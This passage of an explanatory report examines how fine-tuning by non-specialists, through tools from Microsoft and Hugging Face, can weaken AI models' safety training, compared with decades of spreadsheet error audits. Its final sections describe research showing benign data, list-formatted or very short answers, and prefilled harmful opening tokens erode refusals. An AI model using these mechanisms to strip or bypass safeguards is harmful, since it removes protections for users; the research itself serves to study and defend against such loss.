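# Safety loss when non-specialists customize AI models

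## What model customization is and who now does it

Model customization means adapting a finished AI model to a particular task, style or body of knowledge, usually by a person or organization that did not build it. A law firm may want contract drafts in its house style, or a software company may want a support assistant that answers the way its experienced staff do. One way to customize a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning used to require engineers, but several companies now offer tools that let non-specialists do it. Non-specialists here are people who build or customize a model without training in machine learning or software testing.

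Experiments have shown that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples contain nothing harmful and the person doing the training has no harmful aim. That person may never notice the change. Spreadsheets are a precedent, since office workers have built models in them without specialist help and researchers have spent decades finding errors in those models.

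### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that it uses to compute these probabilities. Even a very small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and generally nobody can identify the one that holds a particular fact or rule. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real text more probable.

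A model that has only had this first round of training will continue whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Safety training is the part of this further training that makes a model decline harmful requests and behave within set limits. Like the earlier training, it adjusts the model's weights, in this case until a refusal becomes the probable continuation of a harmful request. The resulting caution is stored in the same weights as grammar, arithmetic and tone, so anyone who later changes those weights can change it too.

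Fine-tuning starts from this finished state. In the supervised form, the customizer supplies pairs, each consisting of an input x and a target answer y, and the training program adjusts the weights θ to maximize

Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over every token yₜ of every target answer. In words, the program takes the probability that the model assigns to each correct token, given the input and the part of the answer that comes before it, and pushes the logarithms of those probabilities up. Training software usually displays the negative of the average, which engineers call the loss. A sample readout in Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from a company that hosts models and datasets, shows the loss falling from 2.41 to 1.23. Converted back, the typical probability of a correct token has risen from about 9% to about 29%.

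The loss formula scores only the target answers. If none of the examples is a harmful request, nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests, and the loss on the screen will fall just as smoothly whether or not the model still refuses them.

A few settings control how much the weights change. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The batch size is the number of examples the program averages over before each adjustment, and an epoch is one full pass through the examples. With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and three epochs, the program adjusts the weights 300 times. Other things being equal, a higher learning rate or more epochs will tend to make the model differ more from the version its developer tested.

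Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, one layer of a model might multiply its input by a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and only 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers for that layer, about 0.4% of the original count. The model that people use runs on the sum, so its behaviour can change a great deal, and the developer's safety training is not secure just because the original weights stay fixed. Discarding the added matrices restores the original model, unless someone has already merged the two into a single file.

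Another form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, does not use target answers. As Microsoft describes it to customers, the model produces outputs, people or automated checks score them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Microsoft recommends it for qualities such as tone or a preference for certain tools. It has a similar blind spot, because a score that covers tone and task success does not reward refusals unless somebody adds them to the scoring.

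### Changes to the weights and changes around them

Much of what businesses call customization does not change the model's weights. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, for example, lets users adjust an AI assistant through what Microsoft calls tuning the context, the tools and the model. In context tuning, users state the task and supply representative examples, from which the system proposes criteria for a good result. Tool tuning connects the assistant to other software, such as a research tool or a style checker. Only model tuning changes the weights, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

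Another common technique, retrieval, searches an organization's documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the relevant passages. Microsoft advises customers that retrieval may be enough when the subject is broad or the information changes daily. It reserves fine-tuning for well-defined, repetitive work that depends on stable content or a particular style. Companies also use filters to block certain inputs and outputs. A filter is separate software, so it can stay in place when the model changes.

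A careless instruction or a misleading document can also make a model behave badly. But a colleague can read the instruction, see the problem and delete it, and the underlying model is still the one the developer tested for safety. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the developer's tests were run on a different model from the one now in use. A reviewer can't spot the problem by reading the new weights, because the file contains only numbers.

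Microsoft's data-protection terms for Copilot Tuning illustrate how hard it is to remove information from a model's weights. If a person whose data was used in training makes a valid deletion request under European privacy law, the customer has to retrain the model. When an organization tightens access to a source document, the new permission does not automatically apply to the model. Undoing a change to the weights generally means returning to an earlier version or training again. Safety can therefore be lost through fine-tuning, more than through instructions or retrieval, without leaving anything an ordinary user can read.

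### Microsoft's tools for business users

The clearest attempt to let office staff fine-tune models is Copilot Tuning, a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Microsoft (2025) announced it at its Build conference that May as a "low-code" capability that would not require a team of data scientists or weeks of work, and later described it as "no-code" in its documentation. Microsoft intended it for business analysts and subject-matter experts. In the company's example, an analyst in a legal department trains a model on the firm's past case briefs and templates, then uses it to draft contracts in the firm's style and terminology.

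In the version Microsoft documented in early 2026, a user began with a template for a common office job, such as writing documents, summarizing them, checking them against company rules or answering expert questions. The template produced an agent, meaning an assistant set up for one kind of task. The user could then choose "Tune" and select documents from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Training ran in the background while colleagues kept using the old version. The system then evaluated the new model against the organization's own criteria to determine whether it was ready to publish.

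Those criteria concern the user's task. In its older guide, Microsoft told users to try sample queries, check that the answers met their expectations for "accuracy and tone", and revise the data or instructions if they did not. Microsoft places its evaluations under its Responsible AI principles, but its description of the tuning process includes no comparison of refusals before and after training, so the legal analyst in the example would have learned whether the contracts read well but not whether the model's refusals had changed.

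According to *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* (2026), a Microsoft notice republished by the IT firm itelio, the public preview of Copilot Tuning began in April 2026 and admitted only organizations with 5,000 or more Copilot licences. But within those organizations, Microsoft switched tuning on by default for every licensed user, although administrators could restrict it. Each eligible customer therefore started with at least 5,000 people who could retrain a model. Microsoft's documentation includes no figures on how many of them did so.

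Microsoft has since paused this version. In an August 2026 notice, preserved in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, the company told administrators that it would make the Tune option temporarily unavailable for five templates and retire a sixth. It would discard any model training unfinished on 20 August, but agents already running on fine-tuned models would continue to use them. Customers could create only untuned agents from the templates until a replacement arrived in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

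Microsoft planned a public preview of the replacement from September 2026 and a general release from December. Those dates are uncertain, since Microsoft's *Customize M365 Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* (2026), a roadmap entry from January, had put general release in June. It is also unclear how much of the new version will involve fine-tuned weights. Microsoft describes it as having a "skill-based architecture" without defining the phrase, and in other AI products a skill is often a package of instructions and scripts. But the company promised guidance on reusing previously trained models, which suggests that the new version will still use fine-tuned weights to some extent.

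Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), an announcement of 2 June, describes a second, more ambitious Microsoft product. It is a managed environment in which a system practises a company's real workflows and improves by reinforcement learning, without touching the live systems. The output includes tuned models, skills and the software that coordinates them. Microsoft promises a guided process with "no need for a data science degree", and it planned to bring the tool to Copilot Studio and to Foundry, its platform for software developers. At launch, however, the product was in private preview, and customers got it through Microsoft's own engineers, who could define the task, set the evaluation criteria and run the tuning.

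The announcement shows why businesses want this. Microsoft's head of employee experience reported that successful task completion in a human resources project rose from 13% to 87%. Microsoft was describing its own product and did not say how many tasks the figure covers, but even a much smaller gain would be attractive. The accounting firm EY said it was tuning an advisory agent to deploy to 75,000 tax professionals. At that scale, nearly everyone who relies on the model will have played no part in training it and will be unable to see what the training changed.

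Frontier Tuning also complicates testing. Microsoft says the system improves continuously and the models change as a company's knowledge grows. If so, a safety test on launch day would cover only a version that the customer may soon replace.

### Fine-tuning by plain request

Users can also have a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on their behalf, handle the training. A Hugging Face tutorial from December 2025 introduces a skill for this, a package of training instructions and scripts that works with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user types one sentence naming a model and a dataset. The agent then checks the format of the data, chooses a rented computer, prepares the training script and estimates the time and cost. Once the user approves, the agent submits the job, and the finished model appears in the user's Hugging Face account.

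The worked example in Hugging Face's tutorial trains Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and retrain), on programming problems with solutions. Hugging Face estimated that this would take 20 minutes and cost about 30 cents. For models with three to seven billion weights, it suggests a budget of $15 to $40. The maximum model size is unclear, because the tutorial gives a range of up to 70 billion weights near the start but later describes the tool as unsuitable above 7 billion.

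A user still has to install the skill from a command line and set up an access token, which would stop many office workers. After that, the agent makes the decisions that used to require training in machine learning. For example, it switches to LoRA for models above three billion weights and chooses a learning rate for users who have never heard of one.

The tutorial includes sensible checks for jobs that crash or fail to learn, but its workflow has no safety test. The agent can confirm that the dataset has the right columns before the user spends money. Hugging Face also urges a small trial run first, because a 50-cent demonstration can prevent a failed $30 job. During training, the user can watch the loss, which should fall steadily. A job that runs perfectly but weakens the model's refusals would pass all of these checks.

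### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is by contrast closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. For years, customers could upload examples, pay for a training job and use the resulting model through OpenAI's servers without speaking to anyone at the company. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI barred new training jobs for organizations that had never run one. On 2 July, it did the same for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

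Models that customers have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 just before the deadline will be able to use it for little more than a week. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one user worried about having wasted money on a tuned model. Another expected six months' warning before GPT-4.1 disappeared, but OpenAI gave three.

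OpenAI gave no reason for its timeline. One forum user speculated that the cause was a shortage of computing power. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for all four models, and some customers may find that a newer model with good instructions meets their needs without any training.

Companies other than OpenAI also sell model customization. Google and Amazon both sold managed fine-tuning through their cloud platforms in 2025, and Microsoft was still adding services in late 2026. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists one of these, Programmed Training, as a public preview. Developers write the training procedure themselves and Microsoft supplies the hardware, so the service is for people who already know how to train models.

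The other option for OpenAI's fine-tuning customers is to switch to an open-weight model. This would be significant for safety, because a company that runs the training and hosts the result can inspect the data and test the model, while someone who trains a downloaded model on their own computer has only the checks they think to run. Some people fine-tune open-weight models to remove the safeguards, but they know what they have made, so the loss isn't accidental. There are no public figures on how many of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have switched to open-weight models, so it is too early to say whether the closure has reduced risky customization or moved it to places where nobody else is checking.

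## What spreadsheet audits found and why the authors had not noticed

Office workers have only recently been able to retrain AI models, so there has been little time to inspect the results. But they have been building spreadsheets since the 1980s, and accounting firms, tax inspectors and academics have checked samples of them for mistakes. These auditors found at least one mistake in most of the large spreadsheets they checked, and experiments suggest that the builders seldom suspected any. Researchers still disagree about how many of the mistakes caused harm.

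### Where the 94% figure comes from

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected seven field audits, which are outside inspections of spreadsheets in real use. The auditors inspected 367 spreadsheets and reported errors in only 24%. However, 273 of the 367 came from a 1992 British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require an extra payment. Panko thought most of the older audits had used methods too weak to catch a majority of errors, so he also gave a separate figure for the four audits from 1997 or later. In those, auditors found errors in 49 of 54 spreadsheets (91%).

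The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG had examined 45 of the 54 spreadsheets. Butler, who had reported the 1992 tax audit, contributed seven more, and Lukasik contributed two. In 2005 Panko updated the table, dropping the two oldest audits and adding two newer ones. In the newer audits, Clermont and colleagues had inspected three workbooks at an industrial firm, and the consultants Lawrence and Lee had reviewed 30 models for financing large projects. The table also kept Hicks's 1995 inspection of a single large budgeting spreadsheet.

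| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 21 | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 20 | "Major" errors |
| Butler | 7 | 6 | Errors large enough to require more tax |
| Lukasik | 2 | 2 | Errors found by rebuilding the model in other software |
| Hicks | 1 | 1 | Errors found by a three-person inspection team |
| Clermont and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Errors of all kinds, including many that changed no number |
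| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 30 | "Issues" with first drafts |
| Total | 88 | 83 | |

Dividing 83 by 88 gives 94%, a figure that people have repeated since. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) gave several reasons to distrust it. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most contained little or no information on what counted as an error or how the auditors had looked for errors. Lawrence and Lee had reviewed first drafts of models that went through an average of six revisions before they were complete. They raised "issues" with 6.9% of the formulas in those drafts but did not define the term.

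Leaving out Lawrence and Lee barely changes the share of spreadsheets with errors, which falls from 94% to 91% (53 of 58). It lowers the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that contain an error, much more. Panko's average cell error rate was 5.2%, based on the 43 spreadsheets with usable data. Without Lawrence and Lee, the average drops to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

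It is also unclear whether better methods explain why the later audits found errors in a much larger share of spreadsheets. Butler reported errors in 11% of the spreadsheets in the 1992 tax audit and in 86% of the seven from the later one, using the same threshold and, according to Powell and colleagues, the same procedure. If the procedure was the same, the seven were probably more likely to contain errors to begin with. A company that pays for an audit may likewise choose the spreadsheets it is already worried about, which would make spreadsheets in general look worse than they are. Or it may choose its most important ones, on which the builders took the most care, and that would make spreadsheets in general look better than they are.

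People still repeat the 94% figure despite all this. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 papers on how to make spreadsheets more reliable. Its introduction cites two earlier works for the claim that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. A publisher's press release, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), then presented the number as the review's own finding. The review had not audited any spreadsheets, and the figure does not support the word "critical" in the headline, since many of the errors behind it were minor.

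### The Dartmouth audits

Powell, Baker and Lawson of Dartmouth College also ran their own audit and described the method in detail in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009). They gathered 50 spreadsheets from consulting firms, a bank, a college, an energy company and other sources, asking for important ones that people had used for some time. Their auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. For each spreadsheet, an auditor ran two checking programs, followed up the warnings, read every formula not yet covered and changed some inputs to see how the results responded. The auditors worked from the file alone and could not ask the builder what a formula was for.

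The researchers found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%) and in 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells (1.79%). The most common error was typing a number directly into a formula, such as entering a tax rate in forty formulas instead of in one cell that all forty refer to. The results are correct until the rate changes and someone fails to update every formula. When the researchers counted only errors that gave a wrong result, the totals fell to 43 spreadsheets (86%) and 0.87% of formula cells. Most of these errors were references to the wrong cell or mistakes in logic.

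Even the narrower count required some judgment. If a spreadsheet listed inflation as 4% but a formula used 3.5%, the auditors recorded a wrong result, although 3.5% might have been the right number. The cell error rate also varied widely between spreadsheets. On the broader definition, it was below 2% in 46% of them and 28% in the worst.

Powell and colleagues thought their figures were almost certainly too low. Their auditors accepted a suspicious formula if they couldn't be sure it was wrong, and they had no way to detect most incorrect input data or a misunderstanding of the business problem. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) also argues that the figures were too low, because the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including the time to run the software and record the errors. That is roughly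 two seconds per formula cell, since the average spreadsheet had about 5,400 of them, although an auditor can pass quickly over copies of a formula already checked.

Powell and his colleagues also studied how errors affected the results of 25 spreadsheets from five organizations. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reproduces their data. Two researchers examined each spreadsheet and then discussed their concerns with the person who had built it. The researchers raised 381 issues, but only 117 counted as errors after these conversations. This is another reason to be wary of Lawrence and Lee's 6.9%. If the issues they found had turned out to be errors at the same rate, the figure would fall to about 2%, though the two teams may have used the word "issue" differently.

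The researchers next corrected each error and recorded how much the relevant output changed. For 47 of the 117 errors, it didn't change. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, five had only errors that made no difference, and 11 had at least one that altered a result. In those 11, the largest single correction changed an output by between 3.6% and 416%, and the largest dollar change was $110 million. Three spreadsheets accounted for $216 million of the roughly $259 million total. These amounts are changes in calculated figures, and the study did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on them.

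### From single formulas to whole spreadsheets

A cell error rate of 1% means that the builder got 99 formulas in every 100 right, which most people would consider careful work. The trouble is that spreadsheets contain so many formulas. Suppose each formula has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that any one formula is right is 1 − e, and the chance that all n of them are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

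1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Cell error rate (e) | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 300 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 72% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Many real spreadsheets are larger than this. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a count of 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, averaging about 2,200 formula cells each. Many of those cells would have been copies of other formulas, so they shouldn't count separately. But even if only one in ten was original, an error rate of 1% would give a spreadsheet of average size an 89% chance of at least one error.

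The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they are not. When someone copies a faulty formula down a column, one mistake becomes many wrong cells. In the 50-spreadsheet audit, each error affected an average of ten cells, so using the cell error rate with the full number of formula cells would greatly exaggerate the risk. Errors also cluster in the difficult parts of a model. Hicks's team found 45 errors in its budgeting spreadsheet, all in five of the 19 modules.

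The equation also assumes the same error rate for every spreadsheet. Suppose half of all builders make no errors and the other half get 2% of their formulas wrong. The average rate is still 1%, but only about 50% of spreadsheets with 300 formulas will contain an error, compared with the 95% in the table. There is some of this unevenness in the Dartmouth data. The auditors found an average of 5.6 errors per spreadsheet, counting only errors that gave wrong results. If those errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, fewer than one spreadsheet in 200 would have had none, but seven of the 50 had none. Differences in size explain part of the gap, and differences between builders and tasks probably explain some of the rest.

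An error in a spreadsheet also doesn't guarantee a wrong final figure. Panko applies the arithmetic to chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next, so a mistake anywhere in the chain reaches the final figure. But spreadsheets also contain side calculations that nobody uses, and errors in those can remain for years without doing harm. The table is more useful for explaining how careful people can produce faulty spreadsheets than for predicting errors in any particular one.

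### Why the builders missed their errors

In three experiments that recorded people entering formulas, between 11% and 21% of cells had an error at some point. Other research found that spreadsheet builders correct most such errors immediately. Panko argues that these corrections contribute to builders' overconfidence. Builders remember the mistakes they fixed but don't know how many remain, so making many corrections feels like proof that they checked carefully.

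In one of the earliest experiments, Brown and Gould (1987) asked nine experienced spreadsheet users to build three spreadsheets each from written descriptions, and 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors. Panko lists this among several studies in which people were highly confident in spreadsheets that turned out to be wrong. He and Featherman later asked students to estimate the chance that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median guess was 10% and the average was 18%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers discussed the results in class and asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no error, well over half the students raised their hands.

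These were students working on an exercise, and professionals with money at stake might be more cautious. But Excel gives both groups the same warnings. It displays an error code when it cannot calculate a formula, such as one that divides by zero, but if a formula adds up the wrong column, Excel displays a number that looks like any other.

Most people decide whether a spreadsheet is right by asking whether the answer looks reasonable. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts about how they controlled errors. All but two used what the researchers called a "sniff test", a quick look at the bottom-line figures. Only 13% used test cases, inputs whose correct results the builder already knows. The interviewees came mainly through personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for managers in general,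 but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two methods.

A sniff test catches only errors large enough to surprise the person looking. Poon and colleagues give the example of a company that pays 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% on anything less. If the builder types ">" instead of ">=", a salesperson with sales of exactly $1,500 receives $45 instead of $75. The formula is correct for every other amount, and $45 is a believable commission. A test case at exactly $1,500 would expose the mistake.

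Large errors can look believable too. One analyst told Caulkins and colleagues about finding a mistake worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which left out a significant part of the analysis, and nobody had noticed in several earlier looks at the results. Checking whether a result seems reasonable works least well when the builder has misunderstood the problem, because the same misunderstanding shapes both the formula and the answer the builder expects. Panko compares such checks to treating a cold with whiskey, which is popular but does not work, though he still recommends them if other checks are done as well.

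Long use can add to the false confidence. Several of the interviewed analysts were certain their spreadsheets had no errors because they had used them successfully many times. Yet one large nonprofit had relied for several years on a faulty return-on-investment worksheet, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. In an experiment by Teo and Tan, participants built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its assumptions to answer "what if" questions, which gave them a second chance to notice mistakes. Only 13 of 70 corrected any, and participants introduced new errors while making the changes.

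Formal testing might have caught more, but few builders do any. Most of the organizations in the interviews had no policy on spreadsheet quality, and many of the managers had never considered one. At least eight said that important spreadsheets sometimes received less checking than ordinary ones, for example because an executive built one alone for an urgent decision or because the contents were so confidential that few people could see them.

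### Whether more expertise would have helped

Many people blame these errors on a lack of training. Poon and colleagues, for example, say it is unsurprising that spreadsheets are badly coded and poorly tested when most of the people who build them have little training in coding or testing. If this explanation is right, experienced builders should do much better than beginners.

In 1999 Panko and a colleague, Sprague, gave the same deliberately simple task to three groups. Among 102 undergraduates, 35% produced a spreadsheet with an error, and the cell error rate was 2.2%. Results were almost identical for 26 MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets. Among 17 MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience, 24% produced a spreadsheet with an error, and the cell error rate was 1.1%. Panko reports that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.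 But with only 17 experienced students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and their cell error rate was half that of the undergraduates.

That ratio also matches findings from other kinds of work. In his later survey, Panko concludes that inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that error rates fall very little after the first six months. Experience probably helps, but even halving the cell error rate from 1% to 0.5% only reduces the chance of at least one error in 300 independent formulas from 95% to 78%.

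In four large collections of industrial code inspections that Panko cites, reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of the lines professional programmers had written. Across 14 laboratory studies of spreadsheet building, with 967 participants, the average cell error rate was 3.9%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a line of code is not equivalent to a formula cell, and code reviewers miss some errors, whereas the laboratory researchers knew the correct answers. Still, the figures don't suggest that trained programmers write nearly error-free code at the first attempt.

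The bigger difference is that programmers test their work afterwards. According to Panko, formal testing takes up about a third of the effort in professional software development, and after several rounds of it, roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contain errors. At a 0.1% error rate, a spreadsheet with 300 independent formulas would have about a 26% chance of containing an error. This evidence suggests that office workers are at a disadvantage mainly because they have no routine for testing, and that a more skilled builder who skipped the tests would still produce many faulty spreadsheets.

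Expertise may matter more for finding errors than for avoiding them, although the evidence conflicts. In a survey by Purser and Chadwick, experienced users spotted far more errors than novices did. Later reviewers give conflicting accounts of a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues. Powell and colleagues report that accounting expertise and spreadsheet expertise both helped people find errors, while Panko reports that spreadsheet experience made people faster but no more successful.

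One of the five organizations that supplied the 25 spreadsheets is also hard to fit into this account. The researchers found no errors in any of the five spreadsheets from a small consulting firm, which they called "works of art". Only four of the other 20 spreadsheets were clean. At that rate, the chance of five spreadsheets all being clean is about 1 in 3,000. Croll infers that the firm must have had a rigorous process for removing errors. That is plausible, but he singled the firm out after seeing the results and offers no direct evidence of how the firm worked. The researchers mentioned its highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence, so skill may have played a larger part than the experiments suggest.

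### How much the errors matter

Nearly all the spreadsheet users Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had encountered errors, but they disagreed about the consequences. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 considered errors a significant threat to their organization's decisions. Ten used spreadsheets for decisions but weren't particularly worried, and the other nine did not rely on them directly.

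The less worried managers argued that spreadsheets only inform decisions. A manager who also weighs experience and other information may reach the same conclusion from a somewhat wrong forecast as from a correct one. Many spreadsheets also just describe a situation, such as the size of a budget, without recommending anything. The argument is reasonable, but these managers were judging their own decisions, and a manager who never discovered an error could not report the harm it caused. The argument also fails when nobody reviews the output. One health insurer in the study automatically overpaid because the units for prescription pills had changed in a database but not in the spreadsheet.

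Estimates of how many spreadsheets have serious errors vary widely, as do definitions of "serious". KPMG reported "major" errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited, while experienced auditors told Panko in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious ones. Clermont and colleagues identified 1,832 faulty cells in three workbooks. Only 241 were quantitative errors, and the auditors found no wrong result that they thought could have severely damaged the company. A manager who hears that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors could easily imagine much worse errors than these auditors found.

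The most recent study, *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026), classified 121 publicly reported failures between 1995 and 2026, most of them from an archive kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling caused 71 of them. In 1995 an accountant at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain, and one of the company's funds had to withdraw a dividend it had promised to shareholders. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that one mistyped date had cost it about $92 million.

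Thorne and Collins conclude that the damage depends less on the size of the error than on what people use the spreadsheet for. At JPMorgan in 2012, a risk model divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the bank's risk. The same error in a team's holiday rota would have done little harm. The bank's own inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure and maintained it by copying and pasting data.

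The 2026 paper by Thorne and Collins adds good evidence that small errors sometimes do enormous damage, but a collection of disasters can't show whether that happens with one faulty spreadsheet in a hundred or one in a million. Newspapers don't report mistakes that were caught in time, and other mistakes remain undiscovered. For the underlying error rates, Thorne and Collins still rely on research that is mostly from 2008 or earlier.

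It does identify a kind of failure that the audits were not designed to find. In 12 of the 121 cases, the harm came from hidden or embedded data, such as concealed rows that the sender didn't know were there. Eight of the 12 date from 2020 or later, though the increase may partly reflect a more systematic search for recent cases. In 2022, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the government had to run a secret resettlement programme for those it judged to be in danger. An auditor could have checked every formula in the file and passed it, because the leak didn't depend on a calculation error.

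## How training on harmless data weakens refusals

Someone could read every example in a fine-tuning dataset, find nothing harmful and approve the training, and the finished model could still refuse fewer harmful requests than before. Several research groups have produced this effect, but they disagree about the cause. Some think safety training is too shallow to survive further changes to the model, others think the model forgets it, and others blame particular kinds of harmless examples.

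### What one example changes

Suppose a dataset contains a request for five dinner ideas and a helpful answer. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of that answer. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and the program moves the weights a small step along it.

That step also changes the probability of every other answer the model could give, including answers to questions that aren't in the dataset. For a small step, the log-probability of some other text, such as instructions for a burglary, changes by roughly

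η × (g₁ · g₂)

where η is the learning rate, g₁ is the gradient for the dinner answer and g₂ is the gradient for the burglary instructions. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training on dinner ideas makes the burglary instructions slightly more probable. Since the loss formula scores only the target answers, refusals survive only if the steps happen to leave them alone.

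He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, compared the directions of gradients from harmless and harmful examples on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Lists scored 0.05, school maths problems 0.01 and random examples about −0.04 on average. Fine-tuning a model on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils) from 0% to 13%, although the negative score implied that such examples would make harmful answers slightly less likely. The scores are calculated for a single training step and evidently don't predict the effect of many steps.

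One possible reason, proposed in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), is that the first training updates may avoid changing the model's weights in directions that safety is sensitive to, but this separation is unstable, and ordinary training later drifts into those directions.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Those words largely determine what follows, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the help requested. A version of Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced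 each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained model, it continued with harmful content in 42% of cases. This is partly because the usual training examples show refusals that start at the first word. Hardly any show an answer that begins to help and then stops, so the model gets little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer.

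If a model's caution depends on a few opening tokens, fine-tuning can badly weaken it by changing only those tokens. Helpful answers seldom begin with an apology, so training on them could make other openings more likely. To test this, Qi and his colleagues changed the training objective so that it raises a token's probability less strongly once that probability is well above what the original model gave it. This limit is much tighter for the first five tokens.

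Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of chat summaries raised the rate at which Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the limit the rate reached only 3.2%. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the limit and 3.2% with it. The model learned both tasks almost as well with the limit, although its accuracy on maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

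Two other experiments support this. He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The harmful-compliance rate was 13% after training on the original answers and 55.5% after training on the rewritten ones. The researchers suggest that the lists shifted the model's usual opening from "I'm sorry" to "1." In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples with answers shorter than four tokens, so the whole training signal fell on the opening. The model became far more willing to answer harmful requests, but also much less useful. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a version trained on one-token answers gave only the name of a drug.

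This explanation doesn't fit Google's Gemma-1.1-7B well. Its refusals are just as formulaic as Llama's, beginning "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, and Qi and his colleagues found that its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens. Yet its harmful-compliance rate, initially 1.8%, never exceeded 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat summaries, database queries and maths problems. Shallow safety training may make a model vulnerable, but some other factor must determine whether a particular harmless dataset weakens its refusals.

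Developers can also make safety training deeper. Qi and his colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Supplying five harmful tokens then led to a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases, and the model lost less of its safety in later benign fine-tuning (training on harmless data by someone with no harmful aim). *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that giving a model its safety examples in stages has a similar deepening effect. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, this method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models.

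### Forgetting

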